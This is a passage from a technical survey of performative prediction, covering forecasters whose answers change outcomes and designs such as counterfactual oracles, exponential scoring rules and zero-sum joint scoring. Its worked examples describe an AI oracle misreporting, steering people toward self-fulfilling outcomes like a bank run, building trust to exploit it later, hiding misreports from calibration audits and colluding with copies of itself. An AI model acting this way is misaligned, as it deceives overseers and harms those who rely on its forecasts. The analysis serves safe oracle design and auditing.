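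Other methods search directly for the performative optimum. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents one that deploys slightly different policies, compares their rewards after the environment has responded, and moves towards the better ones. It provably finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time if the environment responds smoothly, every policy visits every state often enough, and a penalty for predictable behaviour outweighs the environment's response. These conditions are demanding, but when they hold, a reinforcement learning system can learn to exploit its influence without knowing beforehand how the environment will respond, as can a learner with low Stackelberg regret.

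### Other strategies over several rounds

Making people more predictable is the multi-round strategy with the most support. Tsoy and colleagues show it in a model where the forecaster knows how people respond to its forecasts. They also simulated a learner that didn't know the response. It made extreme forecasts at random for four rounds, estimated the response from 100 outcomes per round, and soon settled near the exaggerated forecast that the theory predicts. The hidden-incentives experiments add some evidence from trained learners, but their environments were also artificial. The experiment in which people chose boxes doesn't add evidence because its AI followed a fixed policy.

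Behaviour can be predictable without being steady. Tsoy and colleagues find that if forecasts are strongly self-defeating and the forecaster updates them before people can react, the best strategy can be to alternate between extremes. A traffic service, for example, would send drivers to one road and then to the other, and congestion would swing back and forth in a pattern the service could forecast.

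An oracle could also influence which questions people ask. A question with a 95% answer has an unavoidable expected squared error of 0.0475, compared with 0.24 for a question with a 60% answer. Misreporting by 12 points adds 0.0144 to today's expected error. If the oracle gives equal weight to today's and tomorrow's errors, it benefits from misreporting when this raises the chance of getting the easier question next by more than about 7.5 percentage points. For oracles, this is still only a theoretical argument. In the related model of Huang and colleagues, each verdict determines which test comes next, but the institution designs the sequence and the classifier does not choose verdicts to get easier cases. The closest experiment is the hidden-incentives test, in which simple learners accepted a larger error now to make the next target easier. An overseer can remove this incentive by fixing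 the list of questions in advance, though that would make the oracle less useful to people who need to ask follow-up questions.

The case for building trust also rests on argument, although Liu and Sinchaisri's model supports one step, that people give more weight to advice they consider precise. Suppose an accurate record would raise an oracle's influence α from 0.1 to 0.4 in the linear example. Steering one forecast at the higher influence gains as much as steering 64 at the lower one, so a patient oracle would give up its small early gains to earn trust. Meanwhile, its record would look the same as an honest oracle's.

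Readers who kept checking the oracle's record would limit this strategy. Once the oracle began announcing 80% for events that happened 68% of the time, the gap would reach two standard errors after about 60 forecasts. If readers then stopped trusting the oracle, it would lose its influence, so a patient oracle might exaggerate less. A longer horizon could therefore make an oracle more honest, but only if readers check often enough and respond to what they find.

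## Convergence guarantees that need no assumption about the response

When a school offers help to every student whose reported dropout risk reaches 0.4, no report is correct and retraining alternates forever. Farina and Perdomo prove a guarantee that covers this response and every other, however strong or abrupt. They get it by allowing the solution to be a mixture of models instead of a single model. For each prediction, the institution draws one model at random from the mixture. The mixture is performatively stable if no single model would have a lower expected loss on the data that the mixture produces.

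In the school example, a stable mixture reports slightly less than 0.4 for three quarters of students and exactly 0.4 for the rest. The first group gets no help, and half drop out. The second gets help, and a tenth drop out. Overall, 40% drop out, so 0.4 is the best single number for the pooled data. Its expected squared error is 0.24, about the same as the mixture's, so the school gains nothing by retraining. Yet the reports are 10 points too low for the first group and 30 points too high for the second.

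### From low regret to stability

The guarantee relies on external regret. Suppose a learner deploys a model θ_t in each round t and then observes one case z_t drawn from D(θ_t). After T rounds, its external regret is

Regret_T = Σ ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(z_t; θ).

Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model on the same cases. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that regret grows more slowly than the number of cases, T, for any sequence of cases, even if an adversary sees each model before choosing the case.

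Farina and Perdomo prove that if the learner runs any deterministic no-regret algorithm and mixes its T models with equal weights, the mixture is stable to within Regret_T/T. The proof compares the mixture with an arbitrary alternative model θ*.

1. On the mixture's own data, the rival's expected advantage is the average over rounds of E[ℓ(z; θ_t) − ℓ(z; θ*)], with z drawn from D(θ_t).
2. The learner saw only one case per round, so the advantage on the observed cases differs from the expected advantage by some amount of luck, V_t. The past determines θ_t, and z_t is a fresh draw from D(θ_t), so V_t has an expected value of zero given everything that came before. Such a sequence is a martingale difference sequence. It behaves like the winnings from a series of fair bets, and its expected total is zero even if each bet depends on earlier results.
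3. What remains is the rival's average advantage on the observed cases, which is at most Regret_T/T by the no-regret guarantee.

The proof does not depend on the form of D, because a no-regret algorithm's guarantee already holds against an adversary who reacts to each model, and so also holds for a population that does. The bound holds on average over the cases drawn. A version that holds with high probability has an extra error term that shrinks like 1/√T.

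The rate depends on the loss. Let G be the steepest slope of the loss and W the greatest distance between two models. Online gradient descent adjusts the model slightly after each case to reduce the loss on that case. After T rounds, it gives a margin of at most 3GW/(2√T) for convex losses and G²(1 + ln T)/(2γT) for γ-strongly convex ones. For a yes/no question scored by squared error, G = 2, W = 1 and γ = 2, so the bounds are 3/√T and (1 + ln T)/T. The first bound guarantees a margin of 0.001 after nine million rounds, and the second after about 10,000. Farina and Perdomo also get a rate of about (log T)/T for linear regression with squared error and for logistic regression, although neither loss is strongly convex on every case.

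For a forecaster that adjusts one reported probability, online gradient descent is the same as the stop-gradient training described earlier. The theorem therefore extends the earlier result about such training to discontinuous responses.

Retraining also has such a guarantee when the loss is strongly convex, provided that each refit uses all the data so far instead of only the latest, and that the institution finishes by mixing its models instead of keeping the last one. In the school example, the pooled dropout rate rises whenever the report is below 0.4 and falls whenever it is at or above 0.4, so the reports settle close to 0.4 instead of alternating between 0.5 and 0.1. The number of cases required does not grow exponentially with the number of features, unlike in the finite-sample result of Perdomo and colleagues.

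### Why mixtures can be stable when single models cannot

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a second proof that explains why stable mixtures exist. The proof sets up a game in which the institution chooses a mixture and a critic names a rival model. The critic's payoff is the amount by which the rival beats the mixture on the mixture's data. If the critic went first, the institution could deploy the rival, and the critic would gain nothing. The minimax theorem implies that the order of moves doesn't matter if the payoff is linear in the mixture and concave in the rival, as it is for convex losses. The institution can therefore go first and still keep the critic's gain as close to zero as it likes.

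This argument fails if the institution has to choose a single model, because the payoff can depend on that model in any way. The PPAD-hardness result concerns single stable models, which are fixed points of a function that can be very complicated. It does not apply to stable mixtures, because a stable mixture solves a zero-sum game, for which efficient algorithms exist.

The second proof also leads to a method that needs few deployments. In the school example, which has one parameter, the school first reports 0.5 for everyone and finds a true risk of 0.1, so only lower reports could do better on these data. It then tries 0.25 and finds a risk of 0.5, so only higher reports could do better. By halving the range each time, the school gets within 0.001 of the threshold after ten deployments. It then mixes a report from just below the threshold with one from just above, in a ratio of about three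 to one. With d parameters, the method needs roughly d·log(1/m) deployments to reach a margin of m, and Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do much better when m is at most 1/d. Each deployment must produce enough data to estimate the slope of the loss, so the method suits a platform that collects data quickly but can release only a few dozen models a year.

If the classical conditions hold, meaning the loss is strongly convex and smooth and ρ is at most 1, the institution can replace the mixture from this method with the average of its models, which is stable to within the same margin. In the school example, the average is a report of about 0.4, which is not stable because the response jumps there.

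The loss must still be convex. Suppose the loss is 1 − (z − θ)², which falls as the report θ gets further from the outcome z, and the outcome always equals the report. Every mixture of reports then has a loss of 1, but on the data it produces, at least one of the constant reports 0 and 1 has a loss of at most ¾, so no mixture is stable to within less than ¼. This matters for neural networks, whose loss is not convex in their weights, but not for an oracle that chooses one probability under squared error.

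### Several predictors and arbitrary histories

Nearly the same proof works when several institutions influence one another's data. If each runs a no-regret algorithm on its own losses, none could have done better on average with a single fixed model, given the data that occurred. Earlier results required the square root of the sum of the squared ρ values to be below 1. Two institutions with ρ = 0.6 each meet that condition (0.85), but three do not (1.04). Farina and Perdomo's guarantee needs no such condition. It applies to the joint record, which pairs each institution's model with the models the others used in the same round.

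They also let the data in each round depend on every model deployed so far. This covers populations that adjust slowly and people who try to influence later models. The guarantee is weaker here because it applies only to the sequence of models the learner actually used. An institution that later drew models at random from that sequence would create a different history and might get very different data.

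These results need no assumptions about how people respond. They mainly require the predictor to run a no-regret algorithm, which treats each case as fixed once it arrives. This is close to the old assumption that the predictor ignores its own influence, and a capable oracle violates it.

### Accurate predictions of events that react to them

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, applies similar ideas to Morgenstern's question of whether a public forecast can be accurate. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that accurate forecasts can exist, and Perdomo adds an efficient method for finding them. The method also works for discontinuous responses, provided that forecasts influence only outcomes and not people's features.

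The standard of accuracy is multicalibration. For every test c in a chosen collection, the average of c(x, p)(y − p) must be close to zero, where x is a person's features, p the forecast and y the outcome. If c is always 1, the average forecast must be close to the overall frequency of the outcome. If c is 1 for one school's students and 0 for everyone else, the same must hold within that school.

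One algorithm that achieves this, K29, keeps a record of its past errors. For each report it could make, it adds up those errors, giving more weight to cases and reports similar to the new one. It then picks a report for which the sum is zero. If the sum is positive even at a report of 1, it reports 1, and if the sum is negative even at 0, it reports 0. Whatever the outcome, the new error cannot reinforce the old ones, so the square of the accumulated error grows by at most a fixed amount per round. After T rounds, the accumulated error is therefore at most proportional to √T, and the average error is at most proportional to 1/√T. Drawing at random from the prediction rules used in different rounds gives a forecaster that is accurate on new cases. With 100 tests and a million cases, Perdomo's bound implies that every test is within about 0.021 of zero with 95% probability.

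This guarantee covers tests that change continuously with the report. In the school example, such tests cannot separate reports just below 0.4 from a report of exactly 0.4, so the two groups' errors cancel. An auditor who separated the two groups would find the reports wrong for both.

Treutlein and Hudson use a stricter form of regret that prevents this cancellation. They compare the forecaster with experts who know the event's true probability after each report, but not the outcome. Under mild conditions, the average of this regret goes to zero exactly when the average forecasting error does. The school's mixture has an average regret of 0.03, and no forecaster could reach zero because no report is correct.

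### Strong influence and stable signals

Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that a single model can sometimes converge even when its influence is very strong. This result does assume something about the response, which in the simplest form is that the average outcome for an item x is s(x) + b·h(x). Here h(x) is the model's prediction, b is the strength of its influence, and s(x) is a "stable signal" that the model does not affect. For a video platform, s might be a video's quality and the outcome the time people spend watching it.

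With squared error and a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, each refit replaces h with (s + bh)/(1 + δ). The predictions converge to s/(1 + δ − b) whenever |b| is below 1 + δ. If b is 3 and δ is 6, they settle at s/4, which is too small to be accurate but ranks the videos correctly by quality.

Without the penalty, retraining diverges from almost every starting point, but a stable model exists. It predicts −s/2, which makes the outcome s − 3s/2 = −s/2. If s measures quality relative to the average video, this stable model ranks the best videos last.

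Hardt also shows that two refits are enough to identify the response when b is constant and the data are plentiful. In the linear example with α = 0.6, retraining from 0.9 gives 0.78 and then 0.708. The ratio of the second change to the first is α, and the fixed point of 0.6 can be calculated from α and the refits. An overseer could do this instead of waiting for retraining to converge, but only if the response is linear.

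### What external regret leaves out

External regret does not account for how the data would have differed under another model. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) studies performative regret, which compares the performative risk of each deployed model with the lowest possible performative risk. Performative regret is the counterpart of Stackelberg regret.

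If an oracle keeps reporting p, the best constant forecast for the resulting data is f(p), so the oracle's expected external regret per forecast is (p − f(p))². The table gives both measures for the linear example with α = 0.6 and for the bank run.

| Example | Report | True probability | External regret | Performative regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.080 |
| Linear | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.0256 | 0 |
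| Bank run | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Bank run | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Bank run | 1.00 | 0.946 | 0.0029 | 0 |

A capable oracle has no performative regret, and an honest forecaster has no external regret. The forecast of a 90% chance of a bank run meets the definition of stability, even though a forecast of 10% would have prevented most runs.

A stable model can even have the highest performative risk of any model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to such a model. The outcome is εθ and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ², so the performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ². With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, each refit multiplies θ by 0.75, and retraining converges to θ = 0. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at zero, so every refit makes the model worse.

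Perdomo gives a similar example for calibrated forecasts. An event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and with probability p − 0.01 if p is higher. A forecaster that chooses at random between 0.5 and a number just above it can come as close as one likes to passing every continuous test. Its expected squared error is about 0.25, the highest any forecast can have in this example. A forecast of 0 or 1 would have an error of only about 0.01, because it would make the event almost impossible or almost certain.

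Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them. That makes sense if accuracy is the goal and either outcome is acceptable. But if the event is a bank run, a forecaster that leaves the probability of a run at 50% may be better than one that raises it to 99%, and is certainly worse than one that lowers it to 1%. The 99% and 1% forecasters have the same error, so they have the same performative risk.

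Low external regret also reveals little about where a stable report lies. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study prediction sets that should contain the true outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%, once the model has reached a stable point. They prove that no method can guarantee this in general with informative sets if the sensitivity is 1 or more. (Their sensitivity measures changes in the probabilities of events, which for a yes/no question is the same as the usual sensitivity.)

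Their proof uses two worlds, one where the event's probability is always slightly above the forecast, up to a limit of 99%, and one where it is slightly below, down to a limit of 1%. If the difference is one percentage point, the stable forecasts are 99% and 1%, but a forecast of 50% has an external regret of only 0.0001 in both worlds. A smaller difference makes the worlds harder to tell apart. A learner can therefore be almost stable at 50% without knowing which extreme is exactly stable. When the sensitivity L is below 1, coverage is possible but requires about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data, or 100 times as much at L = 0.9. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also relies on the classical conditions to put confidence regions around a stable model.

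### Auditing a capable oracle

Farina and Perdomo's theorem does not cover a capable oracle, but an overseer can still calculate the oracle's external regret from its forecasts and the outcomes, without knowing f. In the linear example with α = 0.6, the expected regret is 0.0256 per forecast, so total regret grows in proportion to the number of forecasts. The misreport would be easy to detect, because the oracle announces 100% and the event fails to happen about once in every six forecasts.

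External regret can fail to reveal misreporting when the oracle answers different kinds of questions. Suppose half the questions have a fixed point of 0.6 and half have one of 0.4, all with α = 0.4. The oracle reports 0.80 for the first kind and 0.20 for the second, and the events happen 68% and 32% of the time. The best constant forecast is 0.5, with an expected squared error of 0.25. The oracle's expected squared error is 0.232, so its regret against a constant forecast is negative even though every report is 12 percentage points away from the event's actual frequency.

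A calibration audit avoids this problem by grouping forecasts by reported probability, and it would show that events forecast at 80% happened only 68% of the time. The oracle could hide this by also announcing 80% for an equal number of events that have a 92% chance regardless of the forecast. But each of those false reports would add 0.0144 to its error, while steering one question reduces its error by only 0.008. At this level of influence, an oracle optimizing only its score would do better to report honestly than to steer and hide the steering. An auditor who tested each type of question separately, as multicalibration requires, would detect the misreporting anyway.

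The oracle is harder to audit in the bank run because its regret is only 0.0029 per forecast, and an auditor would have to see an average of about 19 forecasts of 100% before one failed. Even an audit that made the oracle report accurately would let it choose between forecasts of 10% and 90%, neither of which would fail a calibration test.

A small tolerance for error makes the higher forecast more attractive to the oracle. Suppose the audit accepts misreports of up to two percentage points. The oracle's best permitted report is about 7% near the low end, with an expected squared error of 0.082, and about 94.5% near the high end, with an error of 0.069. The oracle would therefore choose the high forecast and cause a run about 92.5% of the time. The tolerance helps it more at the high end because depositors respond more strongly there, so a misreport of the same size accompanies a larger shift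 in the outcome.

An overseer can therefore use calibration audits to detect misreporting, but not to tell whether an oracle chose a harmful fixed point over a harmless one. That would require knowing what would have happened after a different forecast. Audits also change the oracle's reports only if they affect its reward. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that strictly proper scoring rules fail to deter manipulation by an expert who can influence the outcome, even when the model includes audits.

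### Learners that find the best-scoring report

Performative regret has the opposite kind of guarantee. Jagadeesan and colleagues give an algorithm whose average performative regret goes to zero if the response is smooth and the learner knows a limit on its sensitivity. The algorithm uses the data from each deployment to judge models it has not tried. In the linear example with α = 0.1, one well-measured deployment at 0.6 gives an error of 0.24. On the same data, a report of 0.8 would have an error of 0.28. Deploying 0.8 would change the data, but that could lower this error by at most 0.02, so the learner can rule out 0.8 without trying it. It can rule out every report below 0.5 or above 0.7 in the same way.

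At α = 0.6, the same deployment rules out nothing, so the learner has to try more reports. When the report is a single probability, the learner's average performative regret still falls at least about as fast as 1/T^(1/3). The learner eventually reports 1.00 in the linear example and forecasts a bank run with certainty in the other. Minimizing performative regret therefore rewards steering, as minimizing Stackelberg regret does, so an overseer who wants honest forecasts should worry if the algorithm succeeds.

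Learners generally need to know more about the response to find an optimum than to reach stability. Farina and Perdomo note that every known method for finding performatively optimal models makes substantial assumptions about the response. That is some reassurance about models with many parameters, but not about a single yes/no question asked repeatedly. There, if people always respond to the same report in the same way, a learner can try every whole percentage many times and keep the one with the best average score, even if f is discontinuous.

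Farina and Perdomo hope to find conditions under which stable and optimal models coincide, so that methods for finding stable models would also find optimal ones. Such conditions would also help an overseer, because if one of the fixed points had the best expected score, a capable oracle could report honestly without giving up any accuracy. In the linear example, this happens only when α is zero.

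## Guarantees designed for a predictor that knows its influence

A developer who expects an oracle to model its own influence can still change how the oracle is scored, what it forecasts, how it learns or what form its answers take. Researchers have proposed at least one design of each kind.

### Scoring rules with exponential stakes

An oracle's misreport is at most the slope of f times the ratio of its stake in the event to the curvature of the score. The stake is how much better the oracle scores if the event happens, and the curvature is the rate at which the stake rises with the report. Under squared error, the ratio can be as large as one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove (Theorem 5) that, for yes/no questions, other strictly proper scores can make it as small as the developer likes.

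The proof uses a stake that grows exponentially with the report. One such score is

e^{Kp}(1/K + y − p),

where y is 1 or 0 as before and the developer chooses K. The stake is e^{Kp} and the curvature is Ke^{Kp}, so the ratio is 1/K at every report. If the slope of f never exceeds L, the misreport is at most L/K.

In the linear example with α = 0.4, setting K to 40 limits the misreport to one percentage point. The oracle then reports about 61.7%, instead of the 80% it would report under squared error, and the event happens about 60.7% of the time. As before, the developer needs a reliable upper limit on the slope of f but doesn't have to know f itself.

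The drawback is that errors are penalized far more at some probabilities than at others. With K = 40, the oracle's penalty for a small error is about 800 times as large near two thirds as near one half, and nearly 500 million times as large near 75% as near 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may forecast badly where the penalty is small. Turtel and colleagues' experiment makes this a realistic concern, since their language models' calibration varied with the proper score used, even among much milder scores.

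Theorem 6 shows that no other scoring rule can avoid the problem. As the permitted misreport (the tolerance) shrinks, the ratio between the largest and smallest penalties for an error must grow exponentially. For a slope of 0.4 and probabilities between 25% and 75%, the theorem's lower bound on this ratio is uninformative at a tolerance of one percentage point, but it exceeds 10,000 at a tolerance of 0.1 points. The problem is milder when influence is weak. With a slope of at most 0.1 and a tolerance of one point, K can be 10, and errors near 75% are penalized about 150 times as heavily as errors near 25%. Exponential scores are therefore most practical where the oracle could not have misreported by much anyway.

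Theorem 7 shows that with three or more outcomes, every proper score allows some misreporting, however extreme the stakes, and that for small slopes the unavoidable error is at least proportional to the slope. Roughly, the possible reports on three outcomes form a triangle, and reports that would score equally well if correct lie along curves inside it. To prevent misreporting in every direction, these curves would have to bend very sharply everywhere, but then they would close into tiny loops instead of crossing the triangle. A developer could ask a separate yes/no question about each outcome, but a single oracle with a combined score would face much the same problem. Separate oracles would avoid it only if each took the others' reports as given.

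An exponential score also gives the oracle a strong incentive to choose some fixed points over others. Under the formula above, the oracle always scores better if the event happens. In the bank-run example, with a tolerance of one point, it would forecast about a 91% chance of a run and be almost exactly right. The mirror-image score, which puts the highest stakes at low probabilities, would make it forecast about 9.5%. A developer who knows which outcome is harmful can choose between the two scores. However, the oracle would then benefit from the same answer to every question, which is risky if it can also affect events through the wording of its explanations.

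### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke keeps an ordinary proper score but applies it only when the answer could not have influenced anyone. After the oracle answers, an "erasure" happens with some small probability. In that case, no person ever sees the answer, and an automated system waits for the outcome and scores the forecast. Otherwise, people read the answer, but only after the oracle has received a reward of zero and shut down.

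All of the oracle's expected reward therefore comes from cases where the outcome doesn't depend on the answer, so its best report is the expected outcome given that nobody reads the report. This holds however strongly or abruptly people would react to a published forecast, so the design needs no assumption about the slope or continuity of f.

It requires that the answer stays hidden, that the oracle cannot tamper with the automated scoring, and that the oracle cannot predict erasures. If the oracle knew that people would read a particular answer, its expected reward would be zero whatever it said, so the score would not favor a true answer over a harmful one.

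Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company had a baseline profit, between 0 and 25, that it would earn without a public forecast. When people read the forecast, the company's profit became 70% of its baseline plus 60% of the forecast. For a company with a baseline of 6, a forecast of 6 therefore produced a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

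The network learned only from erased answers. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on published answers did not, because publishing a correct baseline raises the profit 30% above the forecast. If the questions cover all 26 companies equally, the mean squared error on published answers is about 19. For the company with a baseline of 6, the only forecast that would come true after publication is 10.5, which the network's training does not reward.

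Heitzig objects that a counterfactual forecast describes the wrong world. Someone who asks a question intends to read the answer, so a forecast that assumes nobody reads it rests on a false premise. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking the AI to forecast a simulated world where it doesn't exist or has no effect on anything else. This proposal uses no erasure, but the same objection applies to it.

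A forecast of what happens if nobody reads it is useful for some decisions but not others. In the school example, if the school gives no help when an erasure hides the report, the counterfactual oracle reports the 50% risk of dropping out without help. The school needs that number to decide who should get help, even though it is wrong once the school acts on it. A depositor who wants to know whether other depositors will withdraw their money after reading the same forecast needs one that accounts for its effect on them.

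The design also restricts which questions people can ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that a forecast of whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tries the treatment after an erasure. People can't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might predict this and forecast a world in which people read the second answer. Feedback is scarce too, because only about one question in a hundred is scored if erasures happen 1% of the time.

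Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a "low-bandwidth" oracle for questions whose answers people have to read before the outcome is known. The oracle can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. This limits its influence through persuasive text, but it can still influence the outcome by choosing which listed answer to give. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the design least suitable when naming an unlikely outcome would make it likely.

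### Competing forecasts for each possible action

If a forecast affects the world only through one decision-maker, that person can ask for a separate forecast for each available action. Once the action is fixed, the forecast has no further effect on the outcome. The predictor can still influence which action the decision-maker takes, but *Joint Scoring Rules* presents a way to remove its incentive to do so.

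In an example adapted from the published version of *Joint Scoring Rules*, a patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If an oracle reports both numbers honestly, the hospital gives the care, and the oracle's expected squared error is 0.16. If the oracle instead reports a 95% risk with care and still reports 90% without it, the hospital withholds care, so the false forecast is never tested. The oracle is scored only on its correct 90% forecast, and its expected squared error falls to 0.09.

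Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem affects every single-predictor scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike, if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. *Joint Scoring Rules* avoids their result by using at least two predictors. Each predictor receives its own proper score for the action taken, minus the average of the others' proper scores, so the final scores always sum to zero. The decision-maker judges each action by the most favourable forecast any predictor gives for it.

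Suppose two predictors both report that the patient's risk with care is 95%. The hospital withholds care, and each scores zero. If one switches to the honest figure of 20%, the hospital gives the care, and the honest predictor's expected squared error is lower than its rival's by (0.95 − 0.20)² = 0.5625. Both predictors therefore have a reason to expose the false report. Neither gains by steering the hospital towards a more predictable outcome, because this would help its rival equally.

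If all predictors know the true probabilities, the main theorem guarantees that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew these probabilities too, and every predictor reports honestly about that action. The proof starts from the fact that an honest predictor can never expect a negative score. Since the scores sum to zero, every predictor must expect a score of zero in equilibrium. If a lie had affected the decision, at least one predictor could expect a positive score by reporting the truth, so no equilibrium can include such a lie.

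For actions that the decision-maker doesn't take, a predictor does at least as well by being honest as by lying, but not necessarily better. The decision-maker can strengthen the incentive to be honest by choosing at random among several acceptable actions, without risking a terrible one. Another theorem shows that any symmetric scoring rule with the main theorem's guarantee must be zero-sum, so such incentives are unlikely to arise unless a developer deliberately creates them.

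The experiments used a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Training deliberately rewarded the models for influencing the decision. With ordinary scoring, the models became more accurate about the chosen action. Their accuracy across all actions improved early but then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and results kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. The version that compared two differing predictions from the same model reduced it faster and more completely than just removing the reward for influence.

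These results depend on the predictors being well matched, since in each experiment a model competed with itself or a slightly altered version of itself. Unequal knowledge can bring back the incentive to steer. Suppose treatment A has a 50% risk of death and treatment B a 60% risk. One predictor knows this, while its rival honestly reports 52% for A and 51% for B. If the informed predictor is honest, the hospital chooses A, and the predictor beats its rival by 0.02² = 0.0004. If it reports 55% for A instead, the hospital relies on the rival's figures and chooses B. The informed predictor then wins by 0.09² = 0.0081, and the patient's risk of death is ten percentage points higher.

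Two copies of one model would have equal knowledge, but they might also be more likely to act alike. Because the scores sum to zero, predictors that lie together neither gain nor lose in total. The deterrent is the chance that a rival will expose the lie. A copy that expects the other to tell the same lie has little deterrent, and it might have a reason to lie other than its score.

The method also requires a manageable list of actions. *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that a decision-maker can search a long list by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, so a thousand actions take about ten comparisons. If the descriptions of the actions leave out important details, forecasts can still influence those details. The method could help a regulator decide whether to guarantee a bank's deposits, but it doesn't apply to a public forecast of a bank run, because thousands of depositors act on it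 separately.

### Training that ignores consequences

Counterfactual oracles and joint scoring reward a predictor only for accuracy that its influence cannot improve. Bengio and colleagues go further and remove every training signal that depends on what happens after the predictor's answers are deployed. This also rules out choosing among saved versions of a model by their accuracy after deployment. Later events can enter the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary observations.

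The formal requirement, "consequence-invariance", relies on symmetry. Two possible futures that are equally likely under the system's starting assumptions can be swapped while leaving the past unchanged. A training process is consequence-invariant if it treats each predictor exactly as it would treat the corresponding predictor after such a swap, so it cannot favour a predictor for bringing about one of these futures instead of the other.

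Bengio and colleagues give the example of a counter that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of moving up equals whatever probability the predictor announces, provided it is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor could therefore push the counter towards +10 by announcing 75% whenever it is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. A consequence-invariant predictor cannot do this, because the chance it gives for moving up from +3 must equal the chance it gives for moving down from −3. But it could still push the counter towards zero, because reflecting the number line leaves zero in place. The requirement therefore rules out only goals that some symmetry would change.

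The predictor also has to learn how its own announcements affect outcomes. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, harmless situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. A predictor that ignored its influence would fit these examples badly, which would partly answer the earlier objection that historical data contain no such cases.

Their main theorem limits the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using its answers, after a safety filter has screened them, raises the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen factor compared with giving no answers. The theorem sorts all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the most that training can multiply this share within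 a band. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof only averages over the bands, so the strength of the result depends on C and R. Nobody can yet calculate either for a real system.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine a safety filter for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users before a particular large-scale harm occurred. If each misjudgement independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They offer this calculation as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. A real model's errors are probably correlated, because a single mistaken belief about which messages are harmless could cause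 thousands of misjudgements. The argument that C is small is also informal, and rests on the idea that nothing in the training signal favours dangerous predictors, so training would favour them only by accident.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the same bound applies even if a capable model develops hidden goals that its training never rewarded, because the model would still need to make a coordinated pattern of errors to cause harm. They also offer a weaker result that doesn't depend on C. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the ideal probabilities implied by its data and starting assumptions, and the system is safe in the limit if those probabilities are safe to use behind the filter. This result doesn't cover how the system behaves before it gets close to the limit.

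The theorem is also least helpful where one answer is enough to cause harm, as in a bank run. Publishing a forecast of 90% would make it correct, so the predictor could cause a run without making any errors, coordinated or not. The design therefore relies on the separate, audited code that chooses among self-fulfilling announcements. One permitted rule is to choose the announcement with the lowest predicted chance of harm, which is 10% here.

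When no announcement would be correct, the code can publish the one with the smallest predicted error. In the school example, the best whole-percentage report by this standard is 39%, which is 11 points too low. A report of 40% would be 30 points too high, but it would get the student help. So even an audited rule can produce a bad result if accuracy is its only criterion.

### Answers that are sets of probabilities

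To choose the least harmful fixed point, someone has to decide what counts as harm. Heitzig's design avoids this judgement by having the oracle report a set of probabilities that is fully determined by a mathematical rule. The oracle still has influence under this design, but it can't choose among self-fulfilling answers.

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. An announcement of 10%, 80% or 90% would be accurate once made, although 80% is unstable. If the oracle declines to answer, the chance of success is 40%.

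Let f(C) be the chance of success after the oracle announces the set C. A reader might focus on only part of C and act as if that part were the whole answer. Heitzig therefore requires C to contain exactly the probabilities that could result from any such reading:

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The empty set counts as one of the parts, and f of the empty set is the chance of success if the oracle declines to answer, so every solution must include 40%.

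Let F(C) be the set on the right-hand side. Adding values to C can add values to F(C) but never remove any, so F preserves order. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, F therefore has a least fixed point, a solution contained in every other solution. The oracle has to report this set. It exists even if f is discontinuous, and it contains a single number if the forecast has no influence.

The least fixed point can be useful even when no single number would be correct. In the school example, retraining alternates between 50% and 10%. If the school gives no help without a forecast, and responds to the pair "10% or 50%" by either giving or withholding help, then that pair is the least fixed point. From it, the school learns the student's risk both with and without help.

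For the start-up, Heitzig assumes that readers respond to the midpoint of the announced range, and that a wide range moves the chance of success back towards 40%. The least fixed point contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40%. It excludes 80% and 90% because a reader who starts from 40% and keeps adjusting to the expected reaction ends up moving down towards 10%.

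The answer is simpler if the oracle may report only intervals. Heitzig assumes that a higher announcement never lowers the chance of the event, that the response has no jumps, and that people react to a range as they would to some single value within it. He proves that the answer is then the interval from the chance with no forecast to the fixed point that repeated retraining would reach from there. In the linear example with α = 0.4, if the event has a 30% chance without a forecast, the answer is 30% to 60%.

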